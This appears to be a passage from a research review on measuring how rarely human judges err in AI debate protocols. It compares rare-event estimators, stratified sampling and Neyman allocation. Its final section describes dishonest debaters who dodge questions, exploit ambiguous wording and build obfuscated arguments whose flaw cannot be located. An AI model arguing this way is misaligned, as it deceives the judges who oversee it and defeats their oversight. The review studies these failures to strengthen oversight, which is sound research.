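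Splitting rarely returned zero. Its estimates were more scattered than those of the pairing method but centred closer to the true rates, while the pairing method systematically overestimated the rates of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu traced some of splitting's severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit between the curve and the real activations. The method can also settle on activations that no text would produce.

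The "true" rates in this benchmark are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a rate of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion strings, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. This error is small compared with the estimators' errors, whose spread ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

### How to score an estimate of a small probability

Ordinary squared error is useless at these rates. If the truth is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a million has a tiny squared error although it is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true rate to the estimate:

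loss = r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and grows much faster for underestimates than for overestimates. It is infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu generalised it. For a true rate R and an estimate m, their loss is

R^(α−2) · ∫ (t − R)(t + s)^(−α) dt, with t running from R to m.

The small shift s keeps the loss finite when m is zero, and α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With s = 0 and α = 2, it is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. Like the Itakura–Saito loss, the modified loss is a proper scoring rule, so nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than their honest estimate.

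| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 5 times too high | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| 5 times too low | 1.37 | 2.39 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |

With the shifts that Parulekar and Liu chose, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has a loss of about 30 at α = 1.5 and about 3,000 at α = 2.

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method's estimates are always 10 times too high, and another's are 5 times too high half the time and 5 times too low the other half. At α = 1.5, the second method has the lower average loss, 1.37 against 2.96. At α = 2, the first does, 1.40 against 1.60. Parulekar and Liu found the same pattern in their results. At α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the pairing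 method did better than splitting because the pairing method tends to overestimate.

In debate, underestimating the judge's error rate could lead a developer to trust a protocol that doesn't work, while overestimating it only makes the developer more cautious than necessary. This is a reason to use an α closer to 2 when comparing methods for estimating judge error, and to be somewhat tolerant of methods that overestimate it.

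### Searching by altering the writer

In the remaining experiments with known rates, the prompt is fixed and the rare event depends on what the model happens to write. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of 319 such events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was a given word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens.

The researchers obtained true rates as low as one in a billion for these events by using the model's own token probabilities. At each step of an ordinary text, the model gives a probability that the next token will be the target. The sum of these probabilities up to the target's first appearance is an unbiased estimate of the rate, so every text contributes information even if the target never appears. For the rarest events reported on GPT-2 Small (50 tokens) and Gemma-2 (10 tokens), the standard errors were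 about 1%. Human judges provide no such probabilities, only verdicts that are right or wrong.

Their method, iterative unalignment, trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often and uses the copy as the proposal distribution. A word can appear in a text in countless ways, and training tends to settle on a few easy ones, which leads to the undercoverage described in the previous section. Yang and colleagues therefore penalize the copy at every step where its next-token probabilities move away from the original's. During training, they strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become uneven and relax it when the weights are stable. In their tests, a fixed penalty failed both when it was too weak, because the copy collapsed onto a few texts, and when it was too strong, because the event stayed rare.

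Training needs a signal that is available before the event has happened. For a target word, Yang and colleagues used the average log-probability of that word across the text. They argue that the signal should be too broad rather than too narrow. The study wastes a few samples if the signal also rewards some harmless texts. But if it misses some of the ways the failure can happen, the copy may hardly ever produce them, and no penalty can restore them. The same advice would apply to a researcher deciding which types of argument to treat as suspicious.

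For single words with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs, while uniform sampling needed 92 million. But an error rate of one in a billion arguments doesn't matter in practice for human judges, and the savings are much smaller at higher rates. Yang and colleagues also tested events that require three words, in any order or in a set order, and several of these have rates closer to the range that matters for debate.

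| True rate | Word order | Samples, uniform | Samples, altered model | Saving in samples | Saving including training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% | Any | 455 | 256 | 1.8× | 0.007× |
| 0.26% | Set | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.02× |
| 0.05% | Any | 5,927 | 384 | 15× | 0.09× |
| 0.01% | Set | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.4× |
| 0.0004% | Any | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
| 0.0001% | Set | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

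With human judges, the column for savings in samples matters more, because judgments cost far more than computation. The accuracy standard is loose, however, since an estimate within a factor of ten of 0.1% can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. Uniform sampling meets that standard once 95% of runs contain at least one event, which takes about 3/ε samples by the rule of three. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage falls as the accuracy requirement rises, so the saving would be smaller in a study that needs a tighter estimate.

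Other search methods did worse on the rarest events. Yang and colleagues tested a random walk through whole texts, developed by Dorman and colleagues (2026). It estimated moderately rare events well but recorded no hits for events with rates below about 10⁻⁵. They also describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026), who push the writing model's activations towards a harmful behaviour and reweight the results. This method was 10 to 20 times more efficient at rates around 0.01%, but it needs initial examples of the harmful output, which a red team could supply in a judge study.

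### Extrapolating from a rate that people can measure

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a problem in which, much as in a judge study, labelling text takes far more resources than generating it. They further trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write secure code. It still occasionally wrote insecure code, but 2,000 samples typically contained no failures. Measuring the rates before and after the extra training took a few hundred thousand samples.

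ALE has three steps. To amplify the failure, the researchers reverse the effect of the extra training. Let M be the original model and N the more secure one. For each possible next token u, the amplified model uses

log p_a(u) = log p_M(u) + a · (log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)) − constant.

Setting a = −1 gives the secure model, a = 0 gives the original, and larger values exaggerate whatever the security training suppressed. To choose a, they generate unlabelled samples at many values and measure how far the model's output has moved from the original's. From this they infer where the failure is common but the logarithm of its rate still rises roughly in a straight line. They then label 1,024 samples at that one value, count the failures, and extend the line back to estimate the rate for the models they care about.

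The slope of the line comes from the same 1,024 samples. The rate at which each failing text becomes more likely as a increases can be calculated from its token probabilities, and the slope is the average of these rates over the failing texts. In Reichherzer and colleagues' running example, 124 of the 1,024 samples failed at a = 4.5, a rate of 12%. For illustration, a slope of 1.5 would put the original model's rate at 12% · exp(−6.75), or 0.014%. This estimate is quite sensitive to the slope, since a slope 10% lower would double it to 0.028%.

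Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000. Some of the counts included as few as five failures, so part of the disagreement comes from noise in the counts.

Reichherzer and colleagues also computed an ordinary importance-sampling estimate by reweighting each batch of 1,024 samples, so their study is a rare direct test of undercoverage. Reweighting was usually the more accurate method when the amplified model produced nearly all the forms that the failure took in the target model. In one such case, the reweighted estimate was 1.3 times too high and the extrapolation was 5 times too high. Reweighting was unreliable when the amplified model produced none of those forms. For one target it gave about 1% of the true rate, while extrapolation was 1.3 times too high. For another, a single heavily weighted failure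 made the reweighted estimate 11 times too high. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by comparing the samples with failures they had found through direct counting, and a real audit would not have those failures.

Extrapolation can fail because nothing guarantees that the line stays straight. All the evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code, and a debate transcript is far longer. Still, ALE is the most promising of these methods for a judge study. M and N could be two versions of a debater, one trained further to avoid misleading arguments, and people would judge about 1,000 amplified arguments. Reichherzer and colleagues used automatic checks that always give the same label for a given output, but the slope calculation also works for human verdicts that vary, provided that e(x), the chance that the judge errs on argument x, doesn't change with the amplification.

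### Spending more effort on promising beginnings

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies a form of splitting to unfinished texts. Small steps aren't necessary here, because two copies of the same beginning will continue differently anyway.

Suppose 100 unfinished stories each carry a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn toxic. The researcher replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, each weighing 0.0004. The researcher then keeps a random 50 of the other 98 stories and divides the remaining weight of 0.98 among them. The model continues all 100 stories to the next checkpoint, where the researcher repeats the process. The estimated rate of toxic stories is the total weight of those that turn out toxic. Liu and colleagues prove that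 this estimate is unbiased however the researcher groups the stories, but a bad grouping makes it noisier.

On a 33-million-parameter story model with a true rate of about 0.0012%, whether the method beat uniform sampling depended on how unfinished stories were grouped. Grouping them by how toxic they were so far made the method only 0.38 times as efficient as uniform sampling, and grouping them at random made it 0.18 times as efficient. The best results, about twice the efficiency of uniform sampling, came from grouping early beginnings by the model's internal activations and switching to the toxicity score later. The activations apparently contain signs of what is coming that are often not visible in the unfinished text.

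Liu and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B produce harmful answers, with 1,024 samples per run and true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. At rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, their estimates varied between runs by about 20% of the true rate. Uniform sampling with 1,024 samples would have a standard error of 19% and 16% of the true rate, so their method was no better. At 0.25%, which is close to the rates of interest for judges, their estimates varied by 27%, compared with 62% for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would need about five times as many samples to match that, but the comparison is based on only five runs.

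The method has a practical advantage over altered proposals. Because all the text comes from the original model, a researcher can reuse the samples after changing the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, their reused estimates stayed within about 15% of the new rates, while estimates from two methods with altered proposals were up to 60% too low. Judge studies may well need this flexibility, since a researcher might later discover that some reference answers were wrong.

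### When only the answers are visible

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) assume they can only send prompts to a model and read its responses, which is roughly a researcher's position with a human judge. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for prompts that make a model write far too much or, on the open models, repeat itself endlessly.

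Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to the prompts. Text cannot be changed in small steps, so they represent each prompt by a short list of random numbers and use a separate language model's vocabulary to translate the numbers into words. A small change in the numbers then gives a related prompt. The score is the length of the response or its degree of repetition, so it measures how close every response came to the threshold. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. However, the probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

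Splitting can't use length for a judge's verdict, but it could use the judge's stated confidence. It would keep the arguments that left judges least sure of the correct answer, have the debater rewrite parts of them, and show the results to new judges. This would be slow, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Noisy ratings would also be a problem. If only one person reads each argument, many of the tenth rated most misleading will be there because their reader was unusually doubtful, and they will get lower scores from a second reader.

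Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast rare language model behaviours by extrapolating across prompts. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, they measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how often repeated sampling on that prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They then apply extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to predict the largest values in a much bigger one. A developer can test a limited set of prompts and forecast how often the worst prompts will produce the behaviour once millions of people use the model.

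The elicitation probability of a prompt corresponds directly to e(x), so the method would use the worst of 1,000 arguments to forecast how misleading the worst of 100,000 is likely to be. This is different from ε, but it matters when debaters search for the judge's weak points. The obstacle is measuring e(x), because it takes several hundred readers per argument to tell whether the argument misleads 1% of people or 0.1%.

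### What a human judge can supply

| Method | Access it needs | Score for partial progress | Calls or labels in the experiments | What a human judge can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided importance sampling | Gradients of the judging model, probabilities of the inputs | The target's logit | 65,536 calls | Verdicts only, so not usable |
| Extrapolation from logits or activations | Logits or activations of the judging model | None | 65,536 calls | Nothing it can use |
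| Splitting in activation space | Activations and final layer of the judging model | The logit margin | A set of recorded activations, then many runs of the final layer | Nothing it can use |
| Black-box splitting | Answers only | Severity of each answer | As few as 200 calls | A confidence rating, at the cost of noise and delay |
| Forecasting from extremes | Repeated answers to each prompt | None | Many answers per prompt | Verdicts, but from hundreds of people per argument |
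| Iterative unalignment | Weights, gradients and token probabilities of the writer | A signal that responds to gradients | 38,400 training texts for single words, then from about 100 to a few thousand labels | The final labels, but not the training signal |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities of two versions of the writer | None | 1,024 labels, plus some 2,600 unlabelled texts in a typical short case | All the labels |
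| Weighted ensemble | Activations of the writer | A score for unfinished texts | 1,024 to 14,336 finished texts | The final labels, but hardly the scores at every checkpoint |

Researchers can't get gradients, activations or token probabilities from a human judge, but they can get all three from the model that writes the arguments. A developer who trains the debaters has the weights of every version. An outside researcher can get the same access with open models, but not with a commercial model that returns only text. For methods in the table that need a training signal or a score for unfinished arguments, a model of the judge would have to provide it, and people would then give verdicts only on the final sample.

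## Does it help to sample more of the arguments suspected to be hard?

A researcher who can't compute an importance weight for each argument can still target the difficult ones through stratified sampling. This requires a rule that sorts arguments into groups before anyone judges them, and a count of how much of the target distribution falls into each group. The rule can be crude. It might mark an argument as suspect if it relies on a statistic, or if a language model rates it as misleading. With a random sample from each group, or stratum, the estimate is

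ε̂ = Σ Wₕ · êₕ,

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of the target distribution and êₕ is the share of wrong judgments in its sample. The estimate is unbiased for any sorting rule, provided that the researcher fixes the sample sizes in advance and samples from every stratum. A bad rule only makes it noisier.

### How to divide 3,000 judgments

Suppose the rule marks 1% of arguments as suspect, and judges err on 8% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The suspect arguments then contribute 0.08 percentage points to the error rate and the rest contribute about 0.02, so ε is about 0.1%.

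If a different judge reads each argument, the variance of the estimate is

Σ Wₕ² · eₕ(1 − eₕ)/nₕ,

where eₕ is the error rate in stratum h and nₕ is the number of judgments there. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best split makes nₕ proportional to Wₕ · σₕ, the size of the stratum times the standard deviation of a single judgment in it. Here σₕ is √(eₕ(1 − eₕ)). For the suspect arguments the product is 0.01 · 0.271 = 0.0027, and for the rest it is 0.99 · 0.0141 = 0.0140. Neyman allocation therefore gives the suspect arguments about 16% of the judgments.

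| Split of 3,000 judgments | Suspect | Unsuspected | Errors expected | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 30 | about 2,970 | 3 | 58% |
| Strata in proportion to size | 30 | 2,970 | 3 | 56% |
| Neyman allocation | 487 | 2,513 | 39 | 31% |
| Even split | 1,500 | 1,500 | 120 | 37% |
| 90% to the suspect arguments | 2,700 | 300 | 216 | 81% |

Neyman allocation spends 16% of the judgments on the suspected group, which accounts for 80% of the errors. Because that group makes up only 1% of the arguments, this already samples it 16 times as heavily as uniform sampling does. For small error rates σₕ is close to √eₕ, so this is the same square-root rule as the best proposal distribution in importance sampling. Finding more errors doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The study in the bottom row of the table finds over 200 errors and still gives a worse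 estimate than uniform sampling, because it provides almost no information about the 99% of arguments that weren't suspected to be hard.

For a relative error of 10%, Neyman allocation needs about 28,000 judgments instead of 100,000, which reduces the base pay from $450,000 to $126,000.

The researcher doesn't need to find the exact best split, because giving the suspect arguments any share of the sample between 5% and 40% keeps the relative error below 35%. A share of 20% is also fairly safe if the suspicion is wrong. If judges err on 0.1% of both groups, the relative error is 64% with that share, 58% with uniform sampling, and 81% with an even split.

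### Errors outside the suspect group

The savings from stratification depend mainly on the share of errors the sorting rule misses. If the rule marks 1% of arguments and catches half of all errors, uniform sampling needs 1.7 times as many judgments to reach the same accuracy as the best split of judgments between marked and unmarked arguments. If the rule catches 80% of errors, as in the example, the factor is 3.6, and if it catches 99%, the factor is 27. For a rule that misses a share m of the errors, the factor can't be much more than 1/m, even if the researcher knew the marked group's error rate exactly.

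The missed errors matter even more for an upper bound on ε, which is the quantity debate theory requires. With an even split, 74% of studies find no error among the 1,500 unsuspected arguments. By the rule of three, judges could still be wrong on 0.2% of such arguments, so this group alone could contribute about 0.2% to ε, twice the true total. Adding the suspect group gives an overall 95% bound of about 0.31%. A uniform study of the same size would typically find three errors, which gives a bound of about 0.26%. The even split therefore gives a worse bound than uniform sampling, even though it estimates the rate better. Neyman allocation gives a bound of about 0.24% when it finds no errors among the unsuspected arguments, slightly better than uniform sampling.

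The usual 95% confidence interval understates the uncertainty when a stratum has no observed errors. It extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the estimate, and the estimated standard error for such a stratum is zero. With Neyman allocation, 60% of studies find no error among the unsuspected arguments, so their intervals are computed as if that whole group were error-free. Across all studies, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 75% of the time. Exact binomial limits for each stratum avoid this problem but give much wider intervals.

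### Difficulty scores that are too confident

Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the study is meant to find. One solution is to use a model's scores in their place. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on fully human-labelled data. They hid the labels, revealed only those that a sampling method selected, and compared each estimate with the true average. Three of their datasets record which of two AI responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 comparisons), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). AttributedQA records whether the cited evidence supports each answer, with 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Automatic judges scored every item, and the researchers sorted the items into ten strata by score. In the main experiments, they revealed a quarter of the labels.

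Sorting items into strata by score reduced the squared error even when each stratum received labels in proportion to its size. Without the strata, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for over half of the 19 systems. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in them.

Proportional sampling would barely help a judge study, as the fall from 58% to 56% in the table above shows. It removes only the variance that comes from differences between strata. If people approve 10% of the answers in one half of a dataset and 90% in the other, those differences account for 64% of the variance. They account for only 6% in the example with suspect arguments, because judges are right about most arguments even in the suspect group. A study of rare errors has to use unequal allocation to gain much, and Liu, Zou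 and colleagues had mixed results with it.

They estimated each stratum's standard deviation from the scores alone. For AttributedQA, they treated a score s as the probability that the evidence supports the answer, which implies a variance of s(1 − s) for that label. To this they added the variation of the scores within the stratum. They then split the labels by Neyman's formula. Compared with the proportional split, this improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

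In the best case, the five lowest-scoring strata contained no variation, and the formula moved labels from them to strata where they were useful. In the worst case, people found only 77% of the answers in the top stratum supported, although scores close to 1 implied that almost all of them were. The formula cut this stratum from 25 labels to five, and its contribution to the variance rose more than sixfold.

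The equivalent mistake in a judge study would be to trust a model that puts the chance of judges falling for a certain kind of argument at or near zero. Suppose a researcher believes that judges err on one unsuspected argument in a million, when the true rate is one in 5,000. Neyman's formula then assigns 73% of the judgments to the suspect arguments, and the relative error rises from 31% to 50%. If the researcher believed the unsuspected rate was exactly zero, they would sample none of those arguments and report an error rate of about 0.08%.

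Several groups have found that making the allocation less extreme helps. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that exaggerating the confidence of their automatic judges increased the squared error in 26 of 27 cases, while toning it down reduced the error in 20. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant of 0.75 to every stratum's estimated standard deviation so that no stratum goes almost unsampled. That constant suits the paper's data but would be far too large for rare errors, because a yes-or-no outcome can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the constant would outweigh any real difference between strata. In the two-group example, it would give the suspect arguments 40 of the 3,000 judgments and leave the relative error at 50%.

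Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose how much uniform sampling to mix with targeted sampling. They tried to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate by surveying the people about whom a model was least certain. The model had seen little training data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and the targeted survey was less accurate than a uniform one. They therefore mix the two, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture, and choose the uniform share ρ that minimises the sum of ê²(x)/π(x) over the pool. Here π(x) is the probability that the mixture selects item x, and ê²(x) is an estimate of how far off the model's prediction for x is likely to be. Because ê² may itself be wrong, they minimise the worst case of this sum over a range of possible values for ê². They prove that with large samples the result is at least as accurate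 as uniform sampling, provided that the procedure estimates the best ρ consistently. In a judge study, ê² would have to come from observed errors. A few thousand judgments would include very few errors outside the suspect group, so a fixed share of uniform sampling seems more realistic.

### Learning the split from a pilot

A researcher could instead spend part of the budget on a pilot study to estimate the standard deviations. Cai and Rafi (2022) studied this approach for experiments with a treatment and a control group in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*. They found that using a small pilot to decide how to divide participants between the groups can be worse than dividing them equally. This is particularly true when outcomes are about equally variable in the two groups, or when they have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the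 variance. Rare errors have extremely high kurtosis: about 5,000 for an error that occurs 0.02% of the time, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

In the two-group example, a pilot of 150 suspect and 150 unsuspected arguments would find about 12 errors in the suspect group and, 97% of the time, none in the unsuspected group. In those cases, the unsuspected group's estimated standard deviation would be zero, so Neyman's formula would assign it none of the remaining judgments, when it should receive 84% of them. With a pilot of 600 split between the groups in proportion to their size, at least one group would show no errors 96% of the time.

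In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible, because estimating the standard deviations would itself take many labels. They divide labels between strata in proportion to size and use importance sampling within each stratum. They prove that this beats plain importance sampling only if the benefit of removing the differences between strata outweighs the loss from overriding how the proposal would divide the labels. In the two-group example, it would not. If the score only separates suspect from unsuspected arguments, fixing the suspect arguments' share of labels at 1% brings the relative error back to 56%.

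A pilot also biases the estimate if the researcher pools its judgments with the later ones. Suppose judges err on 2% of the arguments in a stratum. The researcher collects judgments on 50 of them, stops if there are no errors, and otherwise collects 450 more. In 36% of studies the pilot contains no errors, so the estimate for this stratum is zero and no later judgments correct it. In the other studies, the 450 further judgments dilute any excess of errors in the pilot. The pooled estimate therefore averages 1.3%, a third below the true rate.

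Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this effect with pilots that used at least a fifth of the labels. On AttributedQA, pooling the pilot with later labels biased estimates by up to 1.8 percentage points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Averaging the learned split with the score-based split gave better estimates than the score-based split alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But the intervals from averaging contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% for the score-based split alone.

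Unbiased ways of combining the labels have their own drawbacks. One is to count the pilot items only as themselves and estimate the rest of the stratum from the later sample. With a learned split, this had a higher squared error than simple proportional sampling for all 19 systems. Another is to fix the weights of the pilot and the later sample before seeing any outcomes. This made both the estimate and its estimated variance unbiased, but the 95% intervals contained the truth only 85% to 93% of the time. A few very large variance estimates offset many that were too small, so the typical interval was too narrow even though the variance estimates were right on average. The zero standard errors in the two-group example are the same problem, which would be worse at an error rate of 0.1%.

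All this favours choosing a moderate split, such as 20% for the suspect arguments, before collecting any judgments. Doing so loses almost no precision in the two-group example. A pilot can still help to check the instructions or improve the sorting rule, if the researcher leaves its judgments out of the estimate.

### Correcting the estimate with predictions

A model's predictions can also adjust the estimate after people have judged the sample. Prediction-powered inference averages the predictions over the whole pool of arguments, then uses the judged sample to correct them. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that a judge errs on argument x, and let Y be 1 if the judge does err. For a pool of N arguments the estimate is

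ε̂ = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · ξᵢ/π(xᵢ)],

where π(xᵢ) is the probability of selecting argument i for judging, and ξᵢ is 1 if the researcher selects it and 0 otherwise. Wrong predictions don't bias the result, because the judged arguments show how far off the predictions are on average.

For rare errors, the correction achieves little. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that the best possible correction multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. In the two-group example, a model that knew the exact error rate of each group would have r = 0.25 under uniform sampling, so the correction would remove 6% of the variance. Proportional stratification removes the same amount because it uses the same information. Liu, Zou and colleagues found a similar overlap in their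 data. After they sorted items into ten strata, the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

An overconfident correction can make an estimate much less precise. Suppose the researcher counts every suspect argument as a predicted error. Since 92% of those predictions are wrong, applying the full correction to a uniform study would make the variance about nine times as large. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor λ. They suggest setting λ to 1 if the predictions are good, or to ½ to be more cautious, but in this example any λ above about 0.16 makes the estimate worse than no correction. They also describe how to estimate λ from the labels during the study, which introduces a bias that disappears as the sample grows. A uniform study with three errors would give a very unreliable λ.

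### Why the reported savings range from 15% to thirtyfold

In active testing, a model that takes little compute to run helps choose which items people label to evaluate another model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* to estimate the average loss of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, mostly on text classification. The helper model predicted the label for each text, and they were more likely to select texts where its prediction disagreed with that of the model under test. They then applied importance weights to the results, adjusted for never selecting the same text twice. With up to 400 labels, this reduced the squared error by a median of 32%. A 7-billion-parameter model worked well for choosing texts to test a model ten times its size.

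Liu, Liu and colleagues tried the same method on models that gave free-form answers, but importance weighting did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They concluded that the guide was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, and that these questions then received huge weights. They switched to sorting the questions into five strata by how much the guide's ten answers to each question differed in meaning. This needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

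A better guide would hardly have increased that saving. In one of their comparisons, the squared error was 83.7% of that of uniform sampling, and perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would have reduced it only to 82.8%. When outcomes are common, the strata's standard deviations are too similar for unequal allocation to help much. An outcome with a frequency of 20% has a standard deviation of 0.40, and one with a frequency of 50% has 0.50. In the two-group example, the standard deviations differ by a factor of 19. Targeting can therefore help more when errors are rare, but it is also much harder to find out where to target.

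The large gains in efficiency come from studies in which an easily obtained score predicted the rare outcome. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro simulated checking an image classifier that misread 0.99% of handwritten digits. With 100 labels, uniform sampling finds one error on average. Their combination of stratified and importance sampling was about nine times as efficient as uniform sampling, although stratification alone gave no improvement. The classifier's uncertainty predicted its errors well. On a credit-default dataset with an error rate of 19%, the same method was only 1.4 times as efficient as uniform sampling.

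Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, report the biggest saving in labels with human raters. To test whether a unit inside an image-recognition network responds to a particular concept, such as lizards, they measured the correlation between the unit's activity and people's answers about whether each picture shows a lizard. Few pictures do, so a small uniform sample may contain none. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to oversample pictures that probably contained the concept and strongly activated the unit. This reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels, both in simulations and in a test with paid raters.

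*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) deals with even rarer outcomes, in tasks such as record linkage, where only one item in a million may belong to the class of interest. Its sampling method updates the sampling distribution as labels arrive, and had a lower average squared error than existing methods for the same number of labels. The method also starts from a model that predicts each item's label.

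A judge study starts without such a model. SigLIP can recognize a lizard, but a fallacy that fools people is by definition hard for them to spot. Apart from the digit classifier and Marchant's work, these studies also provide little evidence about rates near 0.1%. Berrada and colleagues estimated an average loss, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated a correlation, and Liu, Zou and colleagues mostly estimated the share of people who preferred a response or found an answer supported.

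At such low rates, a targeted study is also very sensitive to wrong reference answers. Berrada and colleagues had one clear failure, on a dataset of film reviews, and traced it to incorrect labels. Of the 136 reviews on which the tested model's answer differed most from the label, 67% were labeled incorrectly, which is about 0.9% of the 10,000 reviews in the pool. With Neyman allocation in the two-group example, each error counted on an unsuspected argument adds 0.04 percentage points to the estimate. If 0.9% of the reference answers were wrong, and the study counted a correct verdict as an error each time, it would report an error rate of about 1% for judges whose true rate is 0.1%.

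## What have deliberate attempts to mislead human judges found?

Targeted sampling reduces the number of judgments needed only if the researcher has some idea which arguments mislead people. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which someone deliberately argues for a wrong answer and a person judges the result. Error rates, where researchers measured them, ranged from 12% to 57%, so these experiments are more useful for learning how judges fail than for estimating how rarely they do.

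### People in the role of the dishonest debater

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI ran physics debates in which people took every role, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges without physics expertise to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes.

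In the early debates, the two sides exchanged short, free-form messages. The dishonest debater often dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the case. Even very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. The team had planned to collect many verdicts and compare them statistically, but failures were so easy to find that they switched to running a few debates, identifying what went wrong and changing the rules. This is closer to red-teaming than to measurement.

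To stop the dodging, the team gave debates a fixed structure. Each side supports its answer with two to four short claims, and the other side objects to some of them. The next round deals with a single disputed claim. The judge decides only the last round, whose winner wins the debate. To be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

This structure made ambiguous wording a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the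 claim under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch. A judge could therefore give a reasonable verdict on the last claim and still award the debate to the wrong side.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment when the opponent made the ambiguous statement. The copy has no information about which claim later became decisive, so it can't adapt its answer. If it gives one consistent meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can copy a language model in this way. Because people can't be copied, the team suggested that human debaters replay the debate from the point of misunderstanding, or that a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds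 should answer. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but didn't claim that it defeats every dishonest strategy.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

A year later, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported a failure that cross-examination doesn't fix. The dishonest debater presents a long argument in which almost every step is correct. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

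Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a huge number that isn't prime but whose factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could probably see that finding the flaw is much harder than checking the honest debater's proof. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments did not look different from honest ones.

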